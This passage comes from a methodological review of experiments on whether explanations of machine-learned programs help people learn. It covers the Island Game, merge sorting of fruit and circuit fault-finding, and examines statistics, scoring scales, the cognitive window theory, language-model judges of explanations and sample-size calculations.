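| Self-learning group | Explained group | Explanatory effect |
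|---|---|---|
| rises from 50 to 70 per cent | rises from 50 to 60 per cent | −10 points: harmful |
| falls from 50 to 40 per cent | falls from 50 to 40 per cent | 0: no effect |

In the second row the explained group gets worse, but the explanations may not be the cause. People near the end of an hour-long session may have been tired, which would probably lower their performance most on the hardest positions. The explained group's decline overstates the harm from the explanations if the self-learners in the trial also got worse, and understates it if they improved.

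The article's abstract nevertheless says that the explanations led to significantly worse performance than unaided learning. Ai and colleagues also list the effect as negative on a poster about the trial, so the explained group probably did finish behind. But as the article words it, the p-value of 0.005 is for the fall, and the article does not name the test used. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, a later paper by the same group, sets a stricter standard. It says that researchers should compare the means of the two groups with an independent two-sample t-test or something similar, and should not call an effect beneficial or harmful if the difference is not significant. The reported gain on wins in two meets this standard, but the article gives no such test for the loss on wins in three.

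Testing three categories of position also gave the researchers three chances of a false positive. Holm's method, a common correction for this, requires the smallest of three p-values to be below 0.017 and the next below 0.025. The fall on wins in three meets its threshold, but the gain on wins in two narrowly misses. The gain would be more convincing if the earlier trials with ordinary Noughts and Crosses had also shown it, but they found no consistent effect.

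Ai and colleagues also ran the Island Game with students at the University of Bamberg. Several left during the experiment, and of the 13 who remained, four were self-learners and nine were in the explained group. Selecting participants by first-test score left two self-learners and seven in the explained group. The researchers observed no explanatory effect, but with only two people in one group they could hardly have detected one.

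### Grading what people write

After the second test, 30 of the online participants and all 13 students described in writing the strategy behind six of their own moves. The software chose the moves, giving preference to wrong ones and to those that had taken a long time. Ai and colleagues graded each answer by how well it matched MIPlain's rule. These are their levels, with their examples for wins in two:

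| Level | What the answer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Meet none of the other criteria | "Follow the instructions" |
| 1 | Describe at least one condition of the rule correctly | "This move gives me a pair" |
| 2 | Describe all the conditions correctly | The move stops the opponent and gets two attacks |
| 3 | Do so unambiguously and in the program's order | The move gives two attacks and stops the opponent from getting a pair |
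| 4 | Explain how one or more conditions lead to a win | The opponent can't win in one turn and can block only one of the two pairs |

They counted levels 3 and 4 as high quality. Level 4 is especially useful because it requires players to explain why the rule works, and a score for correct moves cannot show whether they understand this. A player who has memorised "two pairs for me, none for you" may choose perfectly without realising that the opponent can block only one pair.

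Other parts of the scale are harder to defend. An answer has to give the conditions in the program's order to reach level 3, although the order makes no difference to whether a move wins. The scale also measures agreement with one program. A player could write, "Whatever he does next, I can finish a line", which correctly describes a winning move but mentions none of MIPlain's conditions on pairs. All participants had learned about pairs in the introduction, but the explained group had also seen comments that used pairs to describe winning moves. Ai and colleagues do not report who graded the answers, whether the graders knew which group a participant belonged to, or how often two graders agreed.

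The table shows how many of the answers in each group were of high quality.

| Positions | Online, self-learning | Online, explained | Students, self-learning | Students, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | 9 of 28 | 8 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 12 |
| Win in two | 1 of 33 | 2 of 37 | 1 of 9 | 9 of 23 |
| Win in three | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 19 |

Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved the written answers for wins in two. Online, the group shown explanations gave one more good answer than the group without them. The difference between the student groups is larger, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if every answer came from a different person. The 32 answers came from at most 13 people, so the evidence is weaker still.

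They also conclude that better answers go with better play. On wins in one and two moves, people had chosen the right move in 42 of the 45 cases where they wrote a high-quality answer, and in 56 of the other 127. Part of this association comes from the procedure, because participants were describing their own moves. Someone whose move made only one pair could not truthfully write that it made two, so an honest account of a wrong move could seldom earn a high grade. An experimenter could avoid this by asking everyone to explain the same winning move, whether or not they had found it.

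In the questions about wins in three, nobody described the whole strategy, but 49 of the 86 moves were right. Some of the people who moved correctly may have understood more than they wrote down, and others may have been lucky. In the position with X on square 1 and O on square 2, three of the seven free squares (4, 5 and 7) lead to a forced win, so a person choosing at random would be right 43 per cent of the time. If only moves are scored, lucky players are credited with understanding, and if only the writing is graded, people who play well but explain badly lose marks.

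Moves by themselves can also be hard to interpret. Ai and colleagues gave the ILP system Metagol a single move by a participant who had missed an immediate win, and it learned a program to represent that person's strategy. They describe the strategy in the published article as stopping the opponent from occupying an island, but in an earlier version they describe what appears to be the same move as an attempt to find a pair. An explanation from the participant might have settled which description was right.

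### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed a cognitive window to explain why a program might help with one task and harm performance on another. The window sets one limit on what people have to learn and another on the work they have to do afterwards. It resembles Michie's human window, which Ai and colleagues summarise in their slides as a balance between memory and computation. For example, nobody could memorise a table of four million chess moves, even though using it would require almost no calculation. A short program that searches through every continuation is easy to write down, but nobody could run it in their head.

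The limit on learning starts from the assumption that people search through possible rules, as an ILP system does, but can search only so far. Suppose the system has m templates for rules, each template has at most j conditions, and p predicates are available to fill the slots. One clause, meaning one rule of the program, then offers m choices of template and p choices for each of up to 1 + j slots. For a program of n clauses, the number of possibilities is

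```
B  =  (m × p^(1+j))^n  =  m^n × p^((1+j)n)
```

In the formula, n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a given population can comprehend, so B is the largest space of programs that this population can manage. Ai and colleagues use four templates, two conditions and two predicates (one for making a move and one for counting pairs). Each clause therefore multiplies the space by 4 × 2³ = 32:

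```
2 clauses:   32^2  =  1,024
4 clauses:   32^4  =  about 1 million
7 clauses:   32^7  =  about 34 billion
```

The second limit uses cognitive cost, which represents the mental effort of applying a program. It counts the symbols that someone would have to keep in mind. A variable counts as 1, a constant as its number of characters, and a predicate as 1 plus the total for everything inside its brackets. The final success or failure counts as 1. Cognitive cost is the sum of these counts over every expression that the program evaluates on the way to an answer.

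For their worked example, Ai and colleagues take a position in which X can win at once. Here `e` marks an empty square:

```
x  x  o
e  x  e
o  e  o

the board       b(x,x,o,e,x,e,o,e,o)       1 + 9         =  10

the question    move(board, S)             1 + 10 + 1    =  12
the answer      move(board, new board)     1 + 10 + 10   =  21
success                                                      1

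--
total                                                       34
```

On the new board, X has taken the bottom middle square and completed the middle column. The 34 points cover only the move. A program that also checks for a win or counts pairs has a higher total.

Whether a program takes too much effort to apply depends on the alternative. Ai and colleagues compare MIPlain's program with one from an earlier system, MIGO, which has only the rules for making a move and recognising a win. MIGO's rule for winning in two is to make a move after which the opponent cannot win at once and you can win whatever they reply. Applying it means looking ahead through all the replies. MIPlain replaces this search with a count of pairs, so its program takes less effort to apply for wins in two and three. For wins in one, the two programs take the same effort because they have the same rule.

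The window consists of two conditions. S is the space of programs that the learned program belongs to, and x is a question people answer after studying that program.

```
harm:         E_ex < 0    if  |S| > B
no benefit:   E_ex ≤ 0    if  cost(learned program, x) ≥ cost(minimal program, x)
```

Under the conjecture, an explanation harms participants if the program is too large to learn, and does not help them if applying the program takes at least as much effort as solving the problem with the bare minimum of knowledge. Ai and colleagues find that the rule for winning in one meets the no-benefit condition, the rule for winning in three meets the harm condition, and the rule for winning in two meets neither. This matches their results, but the conjecture does not predict the gain on wins in two, because it only specifies when explanations fail.

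### Does the window explain the results?

The agreement is less impressive than it seems because the prediction depends only on the number of clauses. The formula for the hypothesis space includes templates and predicates, but these appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The formula therefore predicts harm if the program has more clauses than people can comprehend. It implies, implausibly, that a four-clause program written with fifty predicates is no harder to learn than one written with two.

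Ai and colleagues inferred the limit from written answers. Online participants seldom described more than one of the four conditions on pairs in the rule for winning in three, and students seldom described more than two. The inferred limits were two clauses for the online participants and four for the students, although the poster mentions four next to the online results. The trial cannot show which number is right. Any limit from two to six would fit, because MIPlain's program has one clause for wins in one, two for wins in two and seven for wins in three.

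These limits come from the same trial whose results they are supposed to explain. Online, few people may have contributed to both the limit and the scores, because Ai and colleagues call the 30 writers "a different sub-sample" from the 58 people whose scores they analysed. All 13 students wrote answers, including the nine whose scores were analysed. In both groups, the researchers estimated the limit after the second test and had no independently measured limit from which to predict that seven clauses would be too many.

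People's written answers are a doubtful guide to what they can learn. The software gave priority to questions about moves that people had got wrong, and someone explaining a mistake can't be expected to state a winning strategy. People doing small paid tasks may also write as little as they can, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that motivation affects these answers. The definition of the limit is also a problem. It is the number of clauses that everyone in the population can understand, so one person who understood nothing would reduce it to zero. The theory would then predict that any program does harm on average, even if everyone else found it helpful.

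The evidence for the condition on mental effort comes from positions that a player can win in one move. MIPlain's rule for these positions is to complete a line, which is how a player wins the game, and all the participants had learned it in the introduction. We can predict without a theory of mental effort that hearing it again will not help. Ai and colleagues treat the absence of a significant benefit as confirmation of the condition, but 58 people are too few to rule out a modest gain.

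Ai and colleagues' cost calculation also leaves out the effort of counting pairs, which involves checking up to eight lines for each player, and includes only the cost of mentioning the count. A given position also has the same cost on the islands and the grid, because the program does not change, although lines are harder to spot on the islands.

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* revises the measure by limiting how many expressions the calculation includes, to represent the limits of working memory. In its example, a program that merges two one-number lists scores 60 with a limit of four expressions. At that point the program has unpacked the numbers but not yet compared them. The score therefore depends on a limit that researchers have to choose, and they would need an independent way of choosing it.

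Ai and colleagues suggest that the harm on wins in three came from people learning only part of the rule, which is possible but depends on which part they learned. With X on square 1 and O on square 2, four of the seven free squares (4, 5, 7 and 9) give X exactly one pair, and three of those four win. A participant who remembered only "make one pair" and picked one of the four at random would be right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for guessing among all seven.

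A participant who remembered only "make two pairs", from the comments on wins in two, would have to guess here, because X has just one mark on the board and cannot make two pairs in a single move. Before training, the same person might have taken the territory with the most resources, which in this position is the centre and wins. The comments may have replaced a useful habit with a rule that did not apply. If so, the explanation for wins in two, which satisfies the window, could have caused the harm on wins in three.

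Ai calls the theory preliminary, which seems right. The survey *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data* already cites the trial for the broader conclusion that unnecessary explanations can be harmful and cause "cognitive overload". The trial did not measure mental load, and confusion between two rules would explain the fall just as well.

To test the condition on cost directly, an experimenter could explain MIGO's rules to another group, using the same kind of pictures and comments. MIGO and MIPlain both pick winning moves, so the experimenter could compare their effects without changing the task. If the theory is right, MIPlain's rule may help people win in two moves, but MIGO's will not. To test the limit on learning, the experimenter could first measure how many clauses people from the same population can learn in an unrelated task, and then give them programs of three,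 four, five and six clauses. The harm should begin just above the measured limit.

To find out what caused the harm, the experimenter could split participants into three groups. One would see comments only on wins in two, another only on wins in three, and the third no comments. If the group with comments on wins in two did worse on wins in three than the group without comments, confusion between the rules would be the cause. If only the group with comments on wins in three did worse, the length of that rule would be a more plausible cause.

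## Testing longer tasks and transfer

Answers about a program that describes a procedure need finer scoring than answers about the grandparent program. If the experimenter marks answers only right or wrong, someone who sorts ten parcels by weight but gets two adjacent ones in the wrong order scores no higher than someone who ordered them at random. A procedure also gives the experimenter more to study, because people leave a record of the steps they took.

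Two trials have tested programs of this kind. One taught people to merge and sort, and the other taught them to find faults in circuits and then tested them on water pipes and lists as well.

### Merging and sorting fruit

Merge sort builds long ordered sequences out of short ones:

```
start       4   6   5   2   3   1
round 1     4 6     2 5     1 3
round 2     2 4 5 6         1 3
round 3     1 2 3 4 5 6
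```

To merge two ordered sequences, you compare their first items, move the smaller one to the output and repeat. When one sequence runs out, you add the rest of the other without further comparisons. For example, merging 2 4 5 6 with 1 3 takes three comparisons (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4), and then you add 4, 5 and 6.

The trial in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* tested whether novices sort better if they learn merging before sorting or after it, and whether explanations of merging help. A version of Metagol that searches for programs that are short and efficient to run had learned three rules for merging. It then needed only three more for sorting, because it could reuse the merging rules.

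The researchers randomly assigned online participants to four groups. These are the numbers they analysed after selecting people by their scores on the reasoning test:

| Order of lessons | Explanations of merging | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, then sorting | Yes | 20 |
| Merging, then sorting | No | 20 |
| Sorting, then merging | Yes | 20 |
| Sorting, then merging | No | 19 |

In each of the six merging lessons, participants chose between two arrangements of fruit and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The groups with explanations also saw the steps in words and pictures. A typical explanation showed two fruits on the scale, described C as lighter than B, and showed C and then B being added to the output. The other groups saw blank boxes in the same places.

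The four sorting lessons had no explanations, because an explanation of merge sort would have introduced merging too early for the groups that learned sorting first. Instead, participants learned how many comparisons a robot had needed to sort the same fruits, and the researchers encouraged them to use fewer. The researchers also told everyone that the two tasks were connected. The merging test had five questions and the sorting test had eight, and every group took the sorting test last.

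### Scoring a sequence

The researchers scored each answer with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two orders agree:

```
ρ  =  1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Here n is the number of fruits, and each d is the difference between a fruit's rank in the answer and its correct rank. If a participant answers 1 2 6 3 4 5, the differences are 0, 0, 3, −1, −1 and −1. Their squares add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66.

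A perfectly reversed order has a correlation of −1. The researchers reasoned that a person who gives this answer has sorted the fruits and merely forgotten which end to start from, so they ignored the minus sign and halved the result. The table gives an example with six fruits.

| Answer | Correlation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 4 3 5 6 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 2 6 3 4 5 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
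| 4 2 6 1 3 5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 6 5 2 3 1 | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| 6 5 4 3 2 1 | −1 | 0.50 |

The rule for negative correlations raises the scores of people who answer at random. A random order has an average correlation of zero, but its average score is about 0.27 for six fruits and 0.20 for ten. This probably made little difference, because the researchers found few reversed answers.

A more serious problem is that the score does not reflect how people reached the answer. With a balance scale and enough patience, anyone can sort ten fruits perfectly by comparing all 45 pairs. Merge sort needs far fewer comparisons, which is the reason for teaching it, but a person who uses it gets the same score. The score therefore mostly measures how carefully people keep track of their comparisons. A learner who switched to a more efficient method would not score higher unless the method also led to fewer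 mistakes.

Counting comparisons would fill this gap only in part, because someone who guesses without weighing anything would have the lowest count. An experimenter could report the average number of comparisons for correct answers, or limit the number of comparisons and score the order people reach within that limit.

### Does the order of lessons matter?

People who had learned merging first did better on the sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on either test and did not significantly change the effect of the order.

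The group averages for sorting appear only in a graph, but they also follow from figures in the text. For one sorting method in each group, the researchers give the average score of the answers that used it, the average score of the others, and the share of answers in each category. The weighted averages are:

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first | 0.75 | 0.83 |
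| Sorting first | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Participants who learned merging first scored about 0.09 higher on average. The group that learned merging first without explanations had the highest average, so there is no sign of the benefit the researchers expected from explanations. That group scored 0.08 higher than the group that learned merging first with explanations, but the difference could be due to chance.

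The p-value for the order of lessons is probably too small. If each of the 632 sorting answers counts as a separate observation, the published averages and standard deviations give an F of about 10.6, very close to the reported 10.4. The researchers therefore seem to have analysed answers instead of people. But eight answers by one person are not eight independent pieces of evidence, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. If r is the correlation between two answers by the same person, a rough correction is:

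```
corrected F  =  10.4 / (1 + 7r)

r = 0.2:   F ≈ 4.3,   p ≈ 0.04
r = 0.3:   F ≈ 3.4,   p ≈ 0.07
```

Correlations of this size would be unremarkable for people doing the same task eight times, so the evidence for an effect of order is much weaker than it looks.

If the effect is real, it may come from the timing of the sorting test. The groups that learned merging first took the test straight after the sorting lessons, while the others answered eleven questions about merging in between. The researchers acknowledge that people remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, but argue that recall alone doesn't explain why participants also changed their sorting methods. However, a method is easier to keep using straight after practising it, so the timing could explain that change too. Giving the merging-first groups eleven unrelated questions before the sorting test would make the delay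 equal.

The groups also differed in their chance to practise using merging to sort. People who knew about merging when they started the sorting lessons could try it out during those lessons and compare their count with the robot's. People who learned merging afterwards had to apply it to sorting for the first time in the test itself. A teacher might well see this chance to practise as the main reason to teach the simpler skill first.

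The researchers have a more formal explanation. They suggest that knowing how to merge reduces the number of programs a learner has to search through. With merging available, Metagol's program for sorting has three rules and draws on eight predicates. Without it, the program has five rules and draws on six:

```
merging known:       8³  =    512
merging not known:   6⁵  =  7,776
```

On this account, people who learn merging first have a search space about a fifteenth of the size. The calculation leaves out the three rules for merging, which they also have to learn. It also applies only to people who end up using merge sort, and by the researchers' own classification, only 32 of the 632 answers in the sorting test used it.

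### Identifying people's methods

To classify the answers, the researchers recorded which fruits each participant weighed against each other, and in what order. They then ran 24 sorting algorithms on the same fruits and looked for matches. Their example is a participant who sorted 4 6 5 2 3 1 with nine comparisons. The table shows when the participant and merge sort made each one:

| Fruits compared | Participant | Merge sort |
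|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 1st | 1st |
| 2 and 5 | 2nd | 2nd |
| 1 and 3 | 3rd | 6th |
| 2 and 4 | 4th | 3rd |
| 4 and 5 | 5th | 4th |
| 5 and 6 | 6th | 5th |
| 1 and 2 | 7th | 7th |
| 2 and 3 | 8th | 8th |
| 3 and 4 | 9th | 9th |

The participant and the program made the same nine comparisons. A chi-squared test of whether this overlap exceeds chance gives p < 0.001. The order differed only in that the participant compared 3 with 1 earlier, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.9 (p < 0.001). The researchers accepted a match only if both tests were significant and the correlation was positive, because a person who made the same comparisons in reverse order would not be carrying out the same algorithm.

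This is a clever way to learn about people's methods without asking them to describe what they did, and other experiments could use it whenever a task leaves such a record. But it can give false matches, partly because the researchers compared each answer with 24 algorithms, which gave it 24 chances to match. The calculation printed in the paper also includes pairs in which a fruit is weighed against itself. No person or algorithm makes these comparisons, so they count as agreement. With six fruits, a person and an algorithm that each made nine comparisons and shared eight of them would pass the chi-squared test, but they would fail if the calculation left out these pairs.

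The table shows the percentage of answers in the sorting test that matched each type of algorithm.

| Method | Merging first, explained | Merging first, not explained | Sorting first, explained | Sorting first, not explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 16 | 18 | 10 | 24 |
| Dictionary sort | 9 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Mixture of these two | 18 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Quick sort | 24 | 19 | 24 | 16 |
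| Merge sort | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Bubble sort | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| None | 25 | 29 | 36 | 20 |

Dictionary sort is like insertion sort, except that it finds the place for each new item by repeatedly halving the ordered part, as people do when they look up a word in a dictionary. In quick sort, a person picks one item, divides the others into a lighter and a heavier pile, and does the same with each pile. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps those out of order.

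People who had seen explanations of merging used merge sort less often (8 of 320 answers) than people who had seen no explanations (24 of 312). If the explanations had taught people to build a sorting method out of merging, we would expect them to use merge sort more often. The answers come from few people, so the difference may be due to chance.

The researchers nevertheless consider one hypothesis about explanations confirmed, that people who learn merging first and see explanations adopt efficient sorting methods and do better with them. They cite an increase in quick sort among the 20 people in that group, from 7 who used it at least once in the lessons to 13 in the test (p = 0.031). For the other groups, they report significant rises in merge sort (from 2 people to 9) and insertion sort (from 7 to 18), and a rise in dictionary sort that was not significant.

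These comparisons are flawed because the lessons contained four sorting questions and the test contained eight, so people had twice as many chances to use each method in the test. Someone with a one-in-five chance of using quick sort on each question has a 59 per cent chance of using it at least once in four questions and an 83 per cent chance in eight. The number of people using it would therefore rise even if nobody changed their habits. Quick sort's share of answers rose only from 17.5 to 24 per cent in the group whose results support the hypothesis. The rise in merge sort among people who learned merging first without explanations is harder to dismiss, because its share of their answers went from 2 in 80 to 16 in 160.

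*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (*Machine Learning*, 2023) also reports that quick sort led to better scores than other methods in the group with explanations (0.83 against 0.73, p = 0.043). But the other methods include answers that matched no algorithm, many of which probably came from people who had lost track, so almost any recognisable method should score well by comparison. The largest difference in the trial is for insertion sort, which people in the pilot trials already tended to use, in the group that learned sorting first without explanations (0.88 against 0.64).

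### Finding a fault with few tests

In the 2025 circuit trial, participants had to choose which test to carry out first when exactly one component had failed. The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed results from 144, of whom 40 learned on their own, 62 read machine-written explanations and 42 read short explanations by an expert.

One circuit in the researchers' materials has five components, called gates. Gates 1 and 2 feed gate 3, which feeds gates 4 and 5, and these two feed the bulb. Suppose that each gate, like the bulb, needs current through every incoming cable. The bulb is dark, and the tester can supply power at the output of any one gate. If the bulb then lights, the fault is in a gate whose current could reach the bulb only through that point. Otherwise, the fault is elsewhere.

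| Power supplied after | Possible faults if the bulb lights | Possible faults if it stays dark |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Gate 2 | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Gate 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Gate 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Gate 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The best first test is after gate 3, because it comes closest to halving the possibilities. The ILP system Hopper learned this strategy in five steps. It defined when all of a gate's current passes through a given point, used that definition to divide the gates into two groups, counted each group, compared the counts for different test points, and chose the most balanced division.

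A test after gate 1 is not exactly wrong, since it might find the fault immediately. It is just less informative on average. The researchers therefore scored each choice by its information gain, meaning how much it reduces uncertainty about the location of the fault. If all the gates are equally likely to have failed and a test puts a proportion p of them in one group, the gain in bits is:

```
gain  =  −p × log₂(p)  −  (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)
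```

With eight possible faults, the choices look like this:

```
4 and 4:   0.5 × 1    +  0.5 × 1        =  1.00 bit
2 and 6:   0.25 × 2   +  0.75 × 0.415   =  0.81 bits
1 and 7:   0.125 × 3  +  0.875 × 0.193  =  0.54 bits
0 and 8:                                   0 bits
```

Identifying which of eight gates is faulty takes three bits of information. A test that divides the gates four and four provides one bit whatever the result. A test that separates one gate from the other seven provides all three bits if that gate is faulty, but this happens only one time in eight. Otherwise, it rules out only one gate.

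Some circuits have no perfectly balanced test, so the researchers rescaled the scores to give the best available test a score of 1. In the circuit with five gates, the test after gate 3 provides 0.97 bits and scores 1. Each of the other four tests provides 0.72 bits and scores 0.74.

This makes the scale rather lenient. A person who picked one of the five tests at random would average 0.79. If eight gates stand in a row and all seven points between them are available, random choices average 0.80. People who have fully understood the strategy can therefore outscore people who are guessing by only about 0.2 on problems like these. If the experimenter gave credit only for the best test, the corresponding differences would be 0.8 and 0.86. That would be too harsh on someone who chose a division of three and five, which provides 0.95 bits. The experimenter can avoid both problems by subtracting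 the average score for random choices from each score, and dividing by the difference between that average and 1:

```
adjusted score  =  (score − random average) / (1 − random average)
```

On the adjusted scale, guessing averages zero and the best choice is still worth 1. The adjustment shows how large a benefit is relative to what people could have gained, but it doesn't make the benefit easier to distinguish from chance. Problems in which some tests provide no information would make the benefit easier to detect, because poor choices would then lower scores more.

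In each question, people chose only the first test, although finding a fault takes a sequence of decisions. With eight gates in a row, a person who starts in the middle and continues well needs three tests. A person who starts by separating one gate from seven and then continues well needs 3.5 on average. The difference grows only if people keep choosing badly. Someone who tests one gate at a time from one end needs about 4.4 on average. An experimenter could measure this difference directly by letting people continue until they find the fault and counting their tests.

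### From circuits to water and lists

All three groups trained on circuits in three stages. In the first, they identified which gates sent all their current to a particular point. In the second, they judged which gates in two circuits were certainly working after a test. One of the circuits had a path around the test point. In the third, they compared two complete searches for a fault and said which approach was better for finding faults quickly and reliably.

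The test had 15 questions, five each on circuits, water flow and lists. The water problems are isomorphic to the circuit problems. One blockage stops the flow, and the tester can measure the pressure after any junction. In the list problems, people search for a number in an ordered list, which corresponds to a circuit whose gates are in a single row. Everyone answered the circuit questions first, and the researchers randomised the order of the other two sets.

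The list problems do not test everything people could learn from the circuits. In a branching circuit, the hard part is working out which gates lie behind a test point, whereas in a list people only need to look in the middle. Many people already know to do this from guessing games or dictionaries. Someone may therefore do well on lists after learning nothing from the circuits, and someone who understood the branches perfectly may score no higher.

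The pre-registered comparisons showed no significant difference between the groups on circuits, water flow or lists. The first version of the paper compared only two groups, 58 people who read machine-written explanations and 25 who did not, and also found no significant difference (p = 0.13 for circuits, 0.47 for water flow and 0.15 for lists).

If the explanations did not help people with circuits, the domain where they learned the strategy, there was no extra benefit to carry over to water or lists. The trial has therefore not shown that explanations fail to transfer. Testing transfer requires a program and an explanation that already improve people's performance in the original domain.

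People may still have transferred what they learned from the examples and feedback. In the first version of the paper, participants chose more informative tests than a computer choosing at random, in all three domains. The researchers suggest that the problems were easy or that the lessons had taught people enough without explanations. Telling these possibilities apart requires a fourth group that takes the test without any lessons on circuits. If people who had the lessons did no better than this group on water and lists, they were relying on common sense, but if they did better, they had transferred something from the lessons.

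In an exploratory analysis of subgroups, the researchers then found that the expert's short explanations helped people who initially performed well, while the machine-written explanations gave no advantage over self-learning. A short instruction would plausibly help people who already grasp the problem and only lack a rule for choosing. But only 56 people were in the high-scoring category, split across three groups, and searching through subgroups produces some differences by chance.

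Initial performance was measured after people had read the explanations, which could also produce this result by itself. Suppose the expert's text helped a quarter of its readers, whatever their ability, and those readers then answered the first question well. The analysis would count them as people with high initial performance, and they would continue to do well. The text would seem to help people who were already good at the task, even though their good start came from reading it. A difference would still be evidence that the text helped some people, but not that it suits able learners in particular.

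### Language models as authors and judges

The researchers used language models to write the explanations because an expert would otherwise have to write them by hand for every new subject. Two models specialised in code, Qwen2.5 Coder and StarCoder 2, first described Hopper's programs in everyday English. A more general model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then combined these descriptions into an explanation of each task.

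They tried several versions of this process and had three models score the resulting explanations from 1 to 10. Two of the judges, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also wrote explanations, while o3-mini only judged. The judges gave 3,024 scores for the circuit tasks alone. They preferred explanations from the full process to those a single general model wrote without help from the code models, especially when the programs had meaningless names instead of names like `exclusively_powers`.

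The judges also scored explanations for the Island Game and for merging fruit, and again preferred the new ones to the hand-written comments from the earlier trials, which they considered inaccessible and of little educational value. Yet the comments on winning in two moves seem to have helped people in the Island Game. The judges apparently had only the words, with a note marking where each picture belonged, and the comments are hard to understand without the pictures.

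The scoring instructions made the judges likely to prefer long explanations, because the criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, along with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A repetitive explanation can seem deep and detailed, but a participant has to read all of it and work out which part to remember.

For the third circuit task, the researchers wrote a 38-word reference answer, while the machine-written explanation that participants saw has more than 300 words. The reference answer tells people to note the sizes of the two groups for each possible test and to choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine-written explanation introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and then describes how to use them. The model had been instructed to give each relevant part of the program a new name.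 This may suit a program, because other programs can reuse its parts, but it means a reader has to learn four terms before comparing the group sizes.

The researchers suggest that the explanations were too complex for such an easy task, in line with the cognitive window. The trial can't confirm this, because the expert's text differs from the machine's in content as well as length. The explanation for the second task seems to contain a mistake. Hopper's program finds the gates whose current all passes *through* the test point on its way to the bulb. The explanation instead tells people to find the gates that get all their power *from* the test point, and says these are certainly working if the test succeeds.

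In the five-gate circuit, this doesn't affect the division after gate 3, since gates 4 and 5 get all their power from there. But suppose the tester supplies power after gate 1 and the bulb lights. The fault must be in gate 1, so the other four gates are working. None of them gets all its power from gate 1, because gate 3 also needs gate 2. A reader who followed the explanation literally would therefore conclude that no gate was certainly working.

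The researchers had checked the highest-scoring explanations by hand and chosen this one because they thought it represented the strategy correctly. They rejected other highly rated explanations of the same task because those ignored the structure of the circuit. If the explanation they chose does reverse the direction, that error would be enough to explain why it didn't help people, without a theory of mental effort.

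The judges missed other errors too. The rule in one explanation by DeepSeek R1 was to follow a single path from the battery to the bulb, count the gates before and after each test point, and choose the point where the larger count is smallest. On the path through gates 1, 3 and 4, a test at gate 1 has one gate before it and two after, and a test at gate 3 has two before and one after. The rule therefore rates the two tests equally, although the first separates one gate from four and the second three from two. DeepSeek R1 scored the explanation 8 out of 10, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored it 6 and o3-mini scored it 9. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may catch such mistakes more often.

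Judging an explanation is fundamentally different from learning from it, and better models would not change that. A judge had the reference answer and could check whether the explanation included the main points, while a participant had to find those points without knowing what they were, remember them, and apply them to a new circuit. Comprehension scores measure how well participants did this. People who already know the answer are poor at predicting how well others will learn from an explanation, so a panel of human experts might also have given misleading scores.

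The trial shows that a high score from a language model does not guarantee a measurable benefit to people. It does not support the researchers' broader conclusion that there is a systematic gap between the judges' scores and what people learn, because it tested only one machine-written explanation for each of three tasks, and even the expert's text produced no significant benefit overall. When no explanation helps the participants as a whole, we can't rank the explanations by how much they help, so we can't tell how well the judges predicted that ranking.

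To test whether automated scores could replace human subjects, researchers would need many explanations of the same program, some highly rated and some not, and a group of people for each. If the explanations with higher scores also had larger explanatory effects, later experimenters could use the automated judges to choose which explanations to test on people. With 20 explanations and 40 people for each, the study would need 800 participants plus a self-learning group, more than five times the size of the circuit trial. Researchers would have to check the result again for other kinds of program and reader.

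## Sample size, exclusions and null results

No trial of a learned program has recruited close to 800 people. The number of participants a trial needs depends mainly on the smallest benefit the experimenter wants to detect.

### How many people

Researchers usually measure a benefit in standard deviations of the scores. On the chemistry test, one standard deviation was about 2.2 questions out of seven, so half a standard deviation is about one question, or 16 percentage points. By convention, experimenters accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. They also want an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of finding a real difference of the size they care about. If that size is d standard deviations, the calculation for two equal groups is:

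```
people per group  =  2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²  ≈  15.7 / d²

d = 0.5:    63
d = 0.3:   175
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. A t-test requires about one more person per group because it also has to estimate the standard deviation. The usual figure for a difference of half a standard deviation is therefore 64 per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

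The chemistry students who saw the rules scored about 1.15 standard deviations higher than those who had only the data. Thirteen people per group would have been enough to detect a gap of that size, and the researchers had 21. But nobody knew the size of the gap beforehand. The true gap could plausibly be half as large, and detecting that would have needed nearly 50 people per group.

For a finished trial with groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the same formula gives 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) as the smallest difference the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

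| Comparison | People analysed | Smallest difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry: data only, or rules | 21 and 21 | 0.86 |
| Island Game: self-learning, or explanations | 29 and 29 | 0.74 |
| Sorting: without or with explanations of merging | 39 and 40 | 0.63 |
| Circuits: self-learning, or machine-written explanations | 40 and 62 | 0.57 |

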